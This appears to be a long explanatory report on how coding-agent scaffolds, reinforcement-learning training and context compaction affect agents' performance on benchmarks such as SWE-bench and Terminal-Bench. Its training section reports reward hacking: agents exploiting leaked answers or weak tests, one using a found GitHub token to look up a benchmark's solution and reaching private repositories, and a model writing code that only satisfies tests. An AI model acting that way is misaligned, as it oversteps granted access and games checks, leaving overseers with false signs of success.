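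The scaffold was short, but Anthropic had put a lot of work into it. When models got file paths wrong after changing folders, the engineers made the edit tool accept only full paths. The tool also replaced text only if that text appeared exactly once in the file. Anthropic had optimised the scaffold for this model, which may have put older models at a small disadvantage.

The SWE-agent team later built mini-SWE-agent, which drops the special viewer, editor and search tool and gives the model only a command line. PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page says the core of the agent is about 100 lines of Python and reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified with it. The SWE-bench website now uses it as the standard scaffold for comparing models. GPT-4 Turbo had solved only 11% of the Lite tasks with a plain command line, but newer models do well with one.

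With mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the Verified tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet 64.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 76.8%. The advantage of a more elaborate scaffold shrank with each newer model. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent with many more features, was 13.6 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 points ahead with Claude 4 Sonnet. With Opus 4.5, its lead was 0.8 points, according to figures collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*.

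One possible explanation is that newer models can do for themselves what older scaffolds did for them. For example, they can write a script to edit a file safely or rerun a test without a reminder. Another, suggested by Hu and colleagues, is that companies may have trained recent models on very similar tasks. The research group Epoch AI also rates the risk of contamination as high, because the projects are public and models may have read the fixes during training. If so, some of the rise from 53% to 77% reflects memory and practice, and would not carry over to a private codebase.

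Leading models have since surpassed the 2024 scores, reaching about 80% on SWE-bench Verified by the first half of 2026, and the benchmark no longer separates the best of them well. Researchers have moved to harder benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Pro and ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a whole program. Some of these are also approaching saturation, as the high scores reported earlier for SWE-Bench Pro V2 show.

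### Commercial scaffolds on METR's tasks

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their coding products than anyone put into mini-SWE-agent. If that work made agents much better at long tasks, METR's measurements would be too low, because METR uses its own general-purpose scaffolds. METR tested this possibility in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

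METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a basic ReAct loop, and of GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

METR checked whether the differences might be due to chance by recalculating the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half the resamples (50.7%). Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but METR did not consider the difference significant. Similar tests with earlier models had also shown no major improvement.

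METR considered whether its test had been unfair to the products. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex model might have used Codex better than GPT-5 did, though METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A more basic problem is that companies build these products for people who check in on the agent. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more "if you want", although there was no user to answer. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway.

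The test makes it unlikely that a commercial scaffold alone extended a model's horizon from a few hours to days, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. It also provides little evidence about how the products perform with a person present, when prompting the user with a good question at the right time could help a great deal.

### Several models in several scaffolds

Which scaffold works better can depend on the model, so a comparison of two scaffolds using one model may not hold for another. METR saw hints of this when Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a test of 66 combinations in which the ranking of models changed from one scaffold to another. It also cites a test on GAIA in which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points.

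Hu and colleagues ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on three benchmarks in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and the full coding product OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, where the tasks are repairs to existing code, OpenCode's lead shrank from about six points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. But among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the oldest, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with the newest. Weak models may be unable to use OpenCode's extra features, and strong ones may not need them for this kind of task.

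On ProgramBench the pattern was reversed, and only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode. The agent gets a working program that it can run and has to write code that behaves the same way, which can take tens of thousands of lines. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 with mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 with OpenCode, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 45.1 to 52.5. *Harness Engineering* (2026) hypothesizes that each addition to a scaffold brings less benefit than the last. The results on repairs fit that idea, but on a large open-ended task a strong model can apparently still benefit from the additions.

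To find out which features mattered, Hu and colleagues added them to mini-SWE-agent one at a time:

| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max: score | Qwen3.7-Max: steps | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: score | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 104 | 45.1 | 142 |
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.6 | 106 | +3.5 | 164 |
| Subagents for jobs specific to the task | +5.9 | 141 | +4.5 | 190 |
| Compression of the history | −4.9 | 62 | −3.9 | 54 |
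| All features together | +7.4 | 134 | +6.2 | 204 |

The subagents that helped had narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. Subagents with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered the scores. Compression made runs much shorter and cheaper but worse, probably because it removed details of the original program that the agent needed later.

The additional steps were useful only if the agent used them well. When rebuilding a tool called jq, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times to see what it did, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With the full scaffold, the agent ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. When rebuilding a calendar program, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original three times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. With the full scaffold, it ran the original 45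 times first, and its version passed 75%.

Hu and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning turned off and stopped ProgramBench runs at 300 steps instead of the usual 1,000. A model that reasons before acting might plan its own checks and gain less from the added features. The 300-step limit may have favoured scaffolds that do more in each step. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Qwen3.7-Max made about one tool call per step in mini-SWE-agent and two in OpenCode.

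Results from November 2026 are less favourable to elaborate scaffolds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of requests, with each request applying to the code left by the previous one. It made twelve comparisons between a larger scaffold (Codex, OpenHands or pi) and mini-SWE-agent. The larger scaffold did clearly worse in five and clearly better in none. The larger scaffolds may have lost some of their advantage because the test restarted them for each request, and with only 58 chains it could easily have missed small gains.

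*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro when they used the same scaffold, and that changing the scaffold moved scores by more. The six models came from the same period, so they were bound to score alike, whereas the scaffolds in such comparisons range from poor to excellent. Some writers conclude that the scaffold now matters more than the model. That may well be true for a company choosing between this year's best models, but it doesn't explain the growth since 2023, when the available models were far weaker.

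### Lengthening a task without making it harder

Most of these experiments used short tasks. According to Epoch AI, a human engineer could fix most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified in less than an hour. Short tasks are good for isolating the effect of an edit command or a new model over a few dozen steps, but they seldom test whether an agent can keep to a goal for days. The hidden tests also leave out much of what a project wants from a change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to research by its staff under the heading that many solutions that pass SWE-bench would not be merged (accepted into the project).

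Longer real tasks are usually also harder, so using them creates a different problem. Sinha and colleagues avoided this with the running-total experiment described earlier, in which each message contained one word from a list and the model added that word's number to the total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

Nearly all the models got the first addition right almost every time, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 additions without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per addition, that chance would have fallen to 50% only after about 69 additions. Larger models completed more additions without a mistake than smaller ones, although the smaller ones were about as accurate at the start.

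Accuracy might have fallen because the history was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. The experiment with planted wrong answers, described earlier, showed that mistakes lowered accuracy. When the researchers made every earlier answer correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at the hundredth message, so length alone could not explain their decline. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the model had added the new number properly to its last total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake did not automatically make every later answer count as wrong.

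Sinha and colleagues suggest that models make more errors after earlier ones because they first learn to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Making the model larger solved the problem of long histories but did not stop earlier errors from leading to new ones. The same effect may explain part of the drop in SWE-agent's success after a failed edit, though real edits also differ in difficulty.

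The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove it. Asking models to check their earlier work gave mixed results. Gemma models improved for a while and then ran out of context, while Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

The reasoning models probably did better for two reasons. Their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed their old reasoning from the history, so they approached each message more or less afresh. Ordinary models also lasted longer when the researchers showed them only the most recent messages, which is some evidence for the second reason. Showing only recent messages works for a running total, where the model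 needs only the last answer, but an agent repairing a program may need something it read 50 steps ago.

Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even four numbers from the list. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, could add more than 100. GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Taking the most common of many answers from a model without reasoning used as many tokens as reasoning but helped much less.

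These numbers don't measure how long agents can run. The models had no tools, whereas a real agent would write a short program to add the numbers. The task also has only one correct plan, and the score gives no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake, which is a large part of what agents do on long tasks. To see whether the effect occurs in practice, Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that other researchers had labelled. They judged that earlier mistakes leading to new ones played a part in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household. The runs they describe, in which agents repeat the same useless search, resemble the loops that AutoGPT's users complained about.

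## Training models to work through many steps

In the running-total experiment, reasoning models stayed accurate after earlier mistakes, which suggested that training might change how a model continues after an error. Between 2023 and 2026, developers extended training from single answers to whole agent runs. They started with a simpler problem, getting a model to write a command that other software could read.

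### Fine-tuning for tool calls

AutoGPT described its command format in the prompt, and a missing bracket in the model's reply could stop a run. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned (trained further) to recognise when a request needed a tool and to write the call in a fixed format. OpenAI did not describe the training data. A developer lists the available functions, and if a user writes "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday", the model produces a call to send_email with a recipient and a message. In *OpenAI*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison called the feature effectively an implementation of ReAct.

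A readable tool call can still be a bad choice, and models still make format errors with tools they haven't seen before. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. At the start of reinforcement learning on office tasks, 32.2% of the largest model's runs contained a call that was unreadable or named a tool that didn't exist. Almost all of these errors disappeared within 30 rounds of training. In another set of tasks, where the interface constrained the format, the model made 81 malformed calls in 4.74 million.

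### Copying successful runs

The simplest way to teach a model to complete whole runs is to collect successful ones and train it to reproduce their actions. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. The researchers spent about 200 hours of human work getting old versions of the projects to run so that tests could check each attempt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then worked on tasks from the collection. The researchers kept 491 successful runs, averaging about 19 steps each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on them.

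Training improved the largest model's persistence more than its ability to get unstuck. In the same scaffold, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Its average run grew from 24.6 to 31.6 steps, and the share of runs with loops, in which it took the same action three times in a row, fell from 29.4% to 23.8%. On SWE-bench Lite, however, its runs nearly doubled in length and the share with loops rose slightly, from 16.7% to 18.1%.

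Models can also be trained on their own successful runs, with mixed results. When Pan and colleagues added 868 successful runs by their own fine-tuned model to the training data, the model's score on Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. They suggested that a stronger starting model or a more advanced training method might do better. In another scaffold, which restricts the model to predefined stages, this training raised the smallest model's score on Lite from 7.0% to 10.0%, but the largest model's only from 19.0% to 19.7%. The researchers trained only on successful runs, whereas reinforcement learning also uses failed ones.

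### Rewarding the result of long reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and learns from their scores. OpenAI used this method to train o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length, and DeepSeek did the same with DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. For a mathematics problem, the reward can depend only on whether the final answer is correct, so nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. If checking a calculation makes a correct answer more likely, training will tend to make the model check more often.

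This training helped less with software at first. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) collected scores for models run in Agentless, the fixed procedure described earlier. GPT-4o solved 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified and o1-preview solved 41.3%. DeepSeek-V3 solved 42.0% and DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model, solved 49.2%. That seven-point improvement is useful, but Agentless did not let the models use their reasoning to decide what to do next.

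Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, then applied reinforcement learning to real bug reports, still without a tool loop. The model received a report and the full text of the relevant files, and wrote a fix in one reply. Running every project's tests would have been costly and difficult, so they scored each fix from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the developer's and used that score as the reward. A reply in the wrong format received −1. When they tried rewarding only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero, which left the model with little to learn from.

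Given the right files, the original Llama 3.3 model scored 16.6% on repairs using the most common of 20 answers, while the trained model scored 34.8% with a single answer. Much of the difference came from formatting, as only 12.2% of the original model's single answers had the correct format. A version trained on written examples instead of through reinforcement learning got the format right 96.2% of the time and scored 29.6%, only about five points below the reinforcement learning model. The researchers acknowledge that scoring a fix by its similarity to the developer's can penalise a correct fix that looks different.

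### One round of training in a software environment

The next change was to put the tools and the tests inside the training. OpenAI presented o3, released in April 2025, as a model that it had trained with reinforcement learning to use tools. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes the process in much more detail. Together AI and a group called Agentica started from the open model Qwen3-32B and used about 4,500 programming tasks from *R2E-Gym* (2025), leaving out projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified. One round went as follows:

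1. The training software picked 64 tasks and opened eight separate copies of each project, making 512 in all.
2. In each copy, the model worked as an agent. It could run commands, search the code, edit files and submit its work.
3. The software ran a selection of tests on the result. An attempt earned 1 if all of them passed within five minutes, and otherwise 0.
4. The software compared the eight attempts at each task and adjusted the model so that the actions in the better ones became more likely.

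DeepSWE was trained in rounds, each using the model as adjusted after the previous round. After 200 rounds, or about 100,000 attempts, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. The full training run took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips.

The comparison in the last step usually follows a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For attempt i with reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

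Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all attempts at the same task. A positive advantage makes the actions in an attempt more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

In an invented example, a project's date parser crashes on 29 February, and the model tries four times to fix it. The reward depends on tests that the model can't see.

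| Attempt | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the fault, fixes it and submits | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Reads the right file, then edits the wrong one | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Stops the crash but breaks two-digit years, and submits without testing | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Makes the same faulty edit, runs the project's tests, sees the failure, repairs it and submits | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation of 1, 0, 0 and 1 are both 0.5, so the advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 for the successes and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1 for the failures. A success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73, and each failure's about −0.58. If all four had failed, the standard deviation would be zero and the group would provide no information about which actions were better, so the K2 team discards such groups.

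Developers vary the formula. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves, and Together AI left this step out. *GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives the full formula for reasoning but also drops the division for agents. Without the division, the advantages in the example would be +0.5 and −0.5. All three teams exclude the text returned by tools from the update, since the model should learn to choose commands, not to predict their output.

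### How a reward for passing tests can teach repair

Nobody in the example told the model to run the tests. Attempts 3 and 4 contain the same faulty edit. Training on attempt 3 makes that edit less likely and training on attempt 4 makes it more likely, so the two effects roughly cancel. Only attempt 4 contains the test run and the repair, so both become more likely. Over thousands of tasks, the model should develop a habit of checking before submitting if checking often determines whether an attempt succeeds.

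Together AI reports that during training, DeepSWE began to consider unusual inputs after fixing a bug, write scripts to test them, and look for existing tests that its change might have broken. The company says the model also learned to use around 2,000 tokens of reasoning to find a bug but only 100 to 200 for a simple search. Together AI supports these claims with selected examples and did not count how often the model checked its work before and after training.

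Together AI probably encouraged the habits by ignoring, during training, any attempt that reached its limit on time, steps or text, even if the code would have passed. Otherwise, an agent could fix the bug in its first ten steps, go on to edit random files, and still earn a reward for everything it had done. With this rule, the model's average reply became shorter during training while the number of steps rose, as the model spread its reasoning over more steps.

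A model can also learn to correct mistakes by imitation, if the examples contain them. The GLM-5 team kept the faulty parts of the agent runs it used for fine-tuning but excluded them from the training update. The model saw each error and learned to write the correction that followed, without learning to make the error. Discarding every run that contained a mistake would also have removed the examples of recovery.

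In *K2-Horizon*, fine-tuning on example runs did more than reinforcement learning to stop one kind of loop. The K2 team tested its largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a command-line terminal that stays open between commands. Commands there can hang, and the early model often responded by repeatedly trying to interrupt them. Five or more such steps in a row occurred in 12.9% of runs before reinforcement learning and 11.6% after it. Fine-tuning then reduced the figure to below 1%, using examples in which the agent usually waited when the screen had not changed. The terminal data from the last stage before reinforcement learning included 446 moments when the screen had not changed, and the agent did not wait in any of them.

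The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because the K2 team had not used it on terminal tasks, while the example runs came from the same scaffold as the test. Still, a reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces at least occasionally. If the model never waits, there is no successful attempt at waiting to reward, so a demonstration is a more direct solution.

A model rewarded for passing tests also learns from runs that pass by cheating, and it may become better at searching for answers than at repairing its work. The K2 team had another model review 500 successful Terminal-Bench runs, and it flagged 24 for reward hacking, meaning the agent had exploited leaked answers or weak tests. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. In one flagged run, the agent lost the data it was supposed to recover, found a GitHub access token on the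 machine and used it to look up the benchmark's solution. During training, an access token meant to allow more requests to GitHub had also opened the team's private repositories and let agents find solutions there.

### One reward after hundreds of steps

The formula gives the same advantage to everything the model did in an attempt. In attempt 2 above, the agent was right to read the file containing the fault, but the update makes that action less likely along with the bad edit. Such errors tend to average out over many attempts, since reading the right file occurs more often in successes than in failures. Longer runs require more attempts for this to happen, because one reward is spread over more decisions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this "credit assignment" problem, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to a million tokens, with a single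 reward at the end.

Long tasks also produce fewer successes to learn from. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't repair errors. By the pⁿ rule, it completes about 13% of 100-step tasks, and a group of eight attempts has a 68% chance of containing at least one success. For 200-step tasks, the success rate falls to 1.8%, and only 13% of groups contain a success. Most groups of attempts at the longer task are therefore useless for training, although each takes about twice as much compute to produce.

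Together AI ran into this problem with SWE-Gym and another collection of tasks. On many tasks every attempt failed, and the model improved little. R2E-Gym worked better, which Together AI attributed to its mix of easier tasks the model could learn on first and harder ones it could move on to. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) also proposes a curriculum to address rewards that come only at the end.

Partial credit is another remedy. For office tasks, the K2 team had a model grade the submitted files against a list of criteria, so an attempt could score between 0 and 1. Scores then differ within a group even when no attempt is perfect, but training also depends on the grader's judgement.

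Other researchers keep the single final reward and try to divide it more sensibly among the steps:

- *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses information available after the run has ended to re-estimate how much each step was worth.
- *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole run with credit for individual steps. How unlikely the model's own reply was determines the mixture at each step.
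- *Self-Credit* (2026) rescales credit by comparing attempts within a group.

The granularity method had the highest average success rate of the methods tested in a simulated household and a simulated web shop, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but these models are far smaller than the ones that run for hours, and neither simulation resembles a large software project.

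Long attempts also slow training. If each update has to wait for the slowest attempt, most of the hardware sits idle, so the GLM-5 and K2-Horizon teams run attempts and updates at the same time. An attempt may then start under one version of the model and finish under a later one. Both teams discard attempts that contain text from versions that are too old, and the longest attempts are the most likely to be discarded.

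Training this way on runs of several days would be very slow. If each of DeepSWE's 200 rounds had to wait for a ten-day attempt, training would take about five and a half years. Overlapping the rounds would help, but developers who want agents to work for days probably still train them mostly on much shorter runs and rely on the skills carrying over to longer ones.

### Scores before and after training

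The open studies are valuable because they test the same model before and after a stage of training:

| Study | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Imitation of 491 successful runs | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Wei and colleagues | Reinforcement learning without tools | Repairs with the right files supplied | 16.6% | 34.8% |
| Together AI | Reinforcement learning with tools and tests | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42% |
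| *K2-Horizon* | Reinforcement learning in five other areas | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.8% | 46.1% |
| *K2-Horizon* | Further fine-tuning, including terminal runs | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.1% | 70.2% |

DeepSWE is the clearest case of reinforcement learning improving an agent, because Together AI used no example runs from a stronger model. But it does not show that reinforcement learning beats imitation, because SWE-agent-LM, an open model of the same size trained on example runs, scored 40.2%, only two points lower than DeepSWE and in a different scaffold. When Together AI fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on runs by Claude models and then applied reinforcement learning, the score did not improve after 100 rounds.

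Reinforcement learning might make a model more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do, or it might enable the model to do new ones. To investigate, the K2 team had the model attempt each office task 32 times. During training, the average success rate rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. The model began to solve some tasks that it had previously failed in all 32 attempts, but most of the gain was in reliability, which by itself would help a lot with long tasks.

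The K2 team's results on search tasks need more caution because the gain nearly disappears when attempts that ran out of space count as failures. Excluding those attempts, the average reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8%. Counting them as failures, it rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%. The share of attempts that ran out of space also rose, from 14.3% to 22.4%. Most of the text in these runs came from search results, so longer runs mainly involved more reading.

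Better training does not always lengthen a run. Between the start of reinforcement learning and the model's release, the average Terminal-Bench run shrank from 43.6 to 24.9 steps while the score nearly doubled. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored around 80% and needed 11.4 steps on average. A well-trained agent wastes fewer steps on a given task. Runs grow longer when people give such an agent larger tasks, or when it keeps working usefully where an earlier one would have stopped.

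Reports on larger open models usually compare one release with the next, which mixes the effects of agent training with those of other changes. The GLM-5 team built more than 10,000 programming environments from real bug reports and code changes in nine languages. GLM-5 scored 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 41.0% for the previous model, GLM-4.7. In a test of connected programming tasks, where a bad edit can silently break later work, the score rose from 43.0% to 52.3%. On SWE-rebench, which uses recent bug reports that models are less likely to have seen, it rose from 41.3% to 42.1%, well within the margin of error. GLM-5 also had a new architecture and more pre-training, so even the larger gains can't be credited to agent training alone.

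*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shows another difficulty, which is tracing an improvement to its source. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. If the final model is a better agent, the improvement could come from the agent expert, the coding expert or combining them.

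### What the companies disclose and withhold

OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they use reinforcement learning but have disclosed very little about how. OpenAI described GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 that it had trained further on real software engineering work. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that handled only the cases in the tests, and attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. This implies that passing tests earned rewards in training. Neither company has published the number of tasks, the length of the attempts, the computing power used for agent training, or these models' scores immediately before and after it.

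Companies that release their models' weights also withhold much about how they trained them. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) found that, according to technical reports, the developers of Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and other models made artificially generated data the core of their agent training, but released neither the data nor a detailed account of how they made it. Outsiders can test the finished models, but they can't repeat the training with one part removed to measure its effect.

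The open studies show that training alone, with the scaffold unchanged, can roughly double or triple an agent's score. The same methods probably also helped o3, Claude and GPT-5-Codex, whose developers had stronger starting models and far more computing power. But their gains may not have been as large, because a weak model can improve a great deal just by learning a scaffold's format, as the Llama model did with its edits, while a strong one may already use it correctly.

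Another limitation of the studies that use imitation is that they show only that a skill can pass from one model to another, not how the first model acquired it. Pan and colleagues trained their model to imitate GPT-4o and Claude, and most of the example runs for K2-Horizon's final training came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

The largest gap in these studies is that none trained an agent on work lasting many hours. The successful runs in SWE-Gym averaged 19 steps, the K2 team's office and tool-use attempts averaged between 13 and 20, and Together AI tested DeepSWE with a limit of 100. Giving DeepSWE a context window of 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000 added at most two points to its score. The companies whose agents now run for many hours may have trained them on work of that length, or the habits of checking and repair learned in short runs may have been enough. The companies have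 not published enough to show which.

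## Carrying work past the limit of the context window

An agent that works for hours produces more text than its context window can hold. In 2023, an AutoGPT run would have filled GPT-4's window by about the eleventh step. Windows are now more than a hundred times larger, but runs are longer too, and models tend to become less accurate as the window fills. Developers therefore have agents summarise their history, store parts of it in files, or start again with a clean context.

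### From 8,000 tokens to a million

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists the context windows of the four 2026 models in this table. The last column assumes that each step adds 2,000 tokens.

| Model | Year | Context window (tokens) | Steps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, standard version | 2023 | 8,000 | 4 |
| GPT-4, long version | 2023 | 32,000 | 16 |
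| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 200,000 | 100 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | 400,000 | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 1,050,000 | 525 |

Larger windows postpone the limit, and Epoch AI points out that they also let developers use longer attempts in reinforcement learning. But rereading a full window at every step is expensive. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the difference in cost at up to seven times for leading open models.

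### Accuracy in a full window

A model may fail to use information even when it fits in the window. In January 2025, Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused when given more than about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. The models stopped following their instructions and had trouble finding and copying code.

In 2026, researchers still found that models were less accurate on long inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing freely. On one benchmark, its accuracy fell from 93.5% with inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% with inputs of around 20,000. The longer inputs came with different questions, which may have been harder. Question difficulty can't explain a second result, in which Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were all least accurate when the sentence they needed was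 near the middle of the text.

*LEAPS* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. As inputs got longer, models became significantly worse at tracking a changing state and at learning a pattern from examples. Models that performed similarly on simple recall could differ on these skills. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that leading models did well on several of the basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but all of them did much worse as the tasks became harder.

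The losses seem smaller in real agent runs. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which the scaffold shortened the history, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and found no clear difference in the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) ran seven models through sessions of more than 100 requests. Without shortening, the contexts grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens, and most models scored about as well as when they could shorten them. An agent may mainly need its latest test results and the file it is editing, which are usually near the end of the context.

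### Compaction

Most scaffolds deal with a full window by compaction, which works like this:

1. After each step, the scaffold compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold, usually 90% to 95% of the window.
2. At the threshold, it pauses the work and asks the model for a summary of the goal, the decisions made, the progress so far and the next steps.
3. It opens a fresh context containing the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.
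4. The agent resumes work until the context reaches the threshold again.

Scaffolds differ in what they keep and when they compact. Codex, for instance, also keeps the user's most recent messages, and some scaffolds compact at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the window to fill. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that waiting leaves the model working among old and mistaken text for many steps, while compacting at fixed intervals may interrupt it halfway through a subtask and remove something it still needs.

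Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens and takes 30 seconds. A 200,000-token window then fills after 100 steps, or 50 minutes. If the agent replaces its history with a 20,000-token summary, it has room for another 90 steps, so the window fills again 45 minutes later. Over 24 hours, the agent takes 2,880 steps and compacts its history 31 times.

A million-token window would need only five compactions in the same 24 hours, but the model would read an average of about 500,000 tokens per step, compared with 110,000 in the smaller window. Providers charge less for text that hasn't changed since the previous step, a tenth of the normal price in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). This discount lowers the bill but doesn't much change the ratio between the two windows' costs.

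Repeated compaction is risky because the model writes each summary partly from the one before. By the pⁿ rule, a detail from the first hour that has a 98% chance of surviving each compaction has a 53% chance of surviving all 31. At 95% per compaction, the chance is 20%. But an agent that can find the detail again in a file may not need it in the summary.

### Deleting tool results and delegating reading

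A milder way to save space is to delete old tool results. In the version that Salle and colleagues tested, the scaffold keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of tool results and replaces each older result with a short note that it has been cleared. The command stays in the history, so the agent can often run it again if it needs the result. SWE-agent shortened old outputs in a similar way.

According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, its servers delete old results just before the model reads the text, while the developer's own program keeps the complete history. Developers can also have the model's earlier reasoning removed. The scaffold chooses what to delete by age or type, which *Slipstream* (2026) calls brittle because a detail that seems minor can become important many steps later. A summary can in principle keep such a detail, if the model identifies it as important.

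Subagents can keep bulky material out of the main context from the start. The main agent writes a question for a subagent, which opens its own context, searches or reads files, and returns only its conclusions. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a subagent typically uses tens of thousands of tokens and returns 1,000 to 2,000. At 50,000 tokens each, eight subagents could go through 400,000 tokens while adding at most 16,000 to the main context. However, the main agent can't see what the subagents left out. A subagent also knows only what the request contains, which led one to research the wrong person in a 2023 test by ARC Evals.

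### Notes, task lists and version history

MemGPT, a system from 2023, divided an agent's memory into a limited working context and a larger external store. According to *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), the model itself controlled what moved between the two. AutoGPT's vector memory was also an external store. Many recent agents use files, which they can write, search and reorganise with the tools they already have.

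Slack uses structured notes in a system that investigates suspicious events such as unusual logins. A "Director" agent decides which questions to ask and which specialist agents to use. It keeps a journal with six types of entry, including decisions, observations and confirmed facts. Separating observations from facts should help the Director avoid treating a guess as settled when it reads the journal later.

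Notes help only if the model writes useful ones. Anthropic had several Claude models play Pokémon with a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders, including lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges. Opus 4.6 is also a better player in other ways, so its notes don't account for all of its lead.

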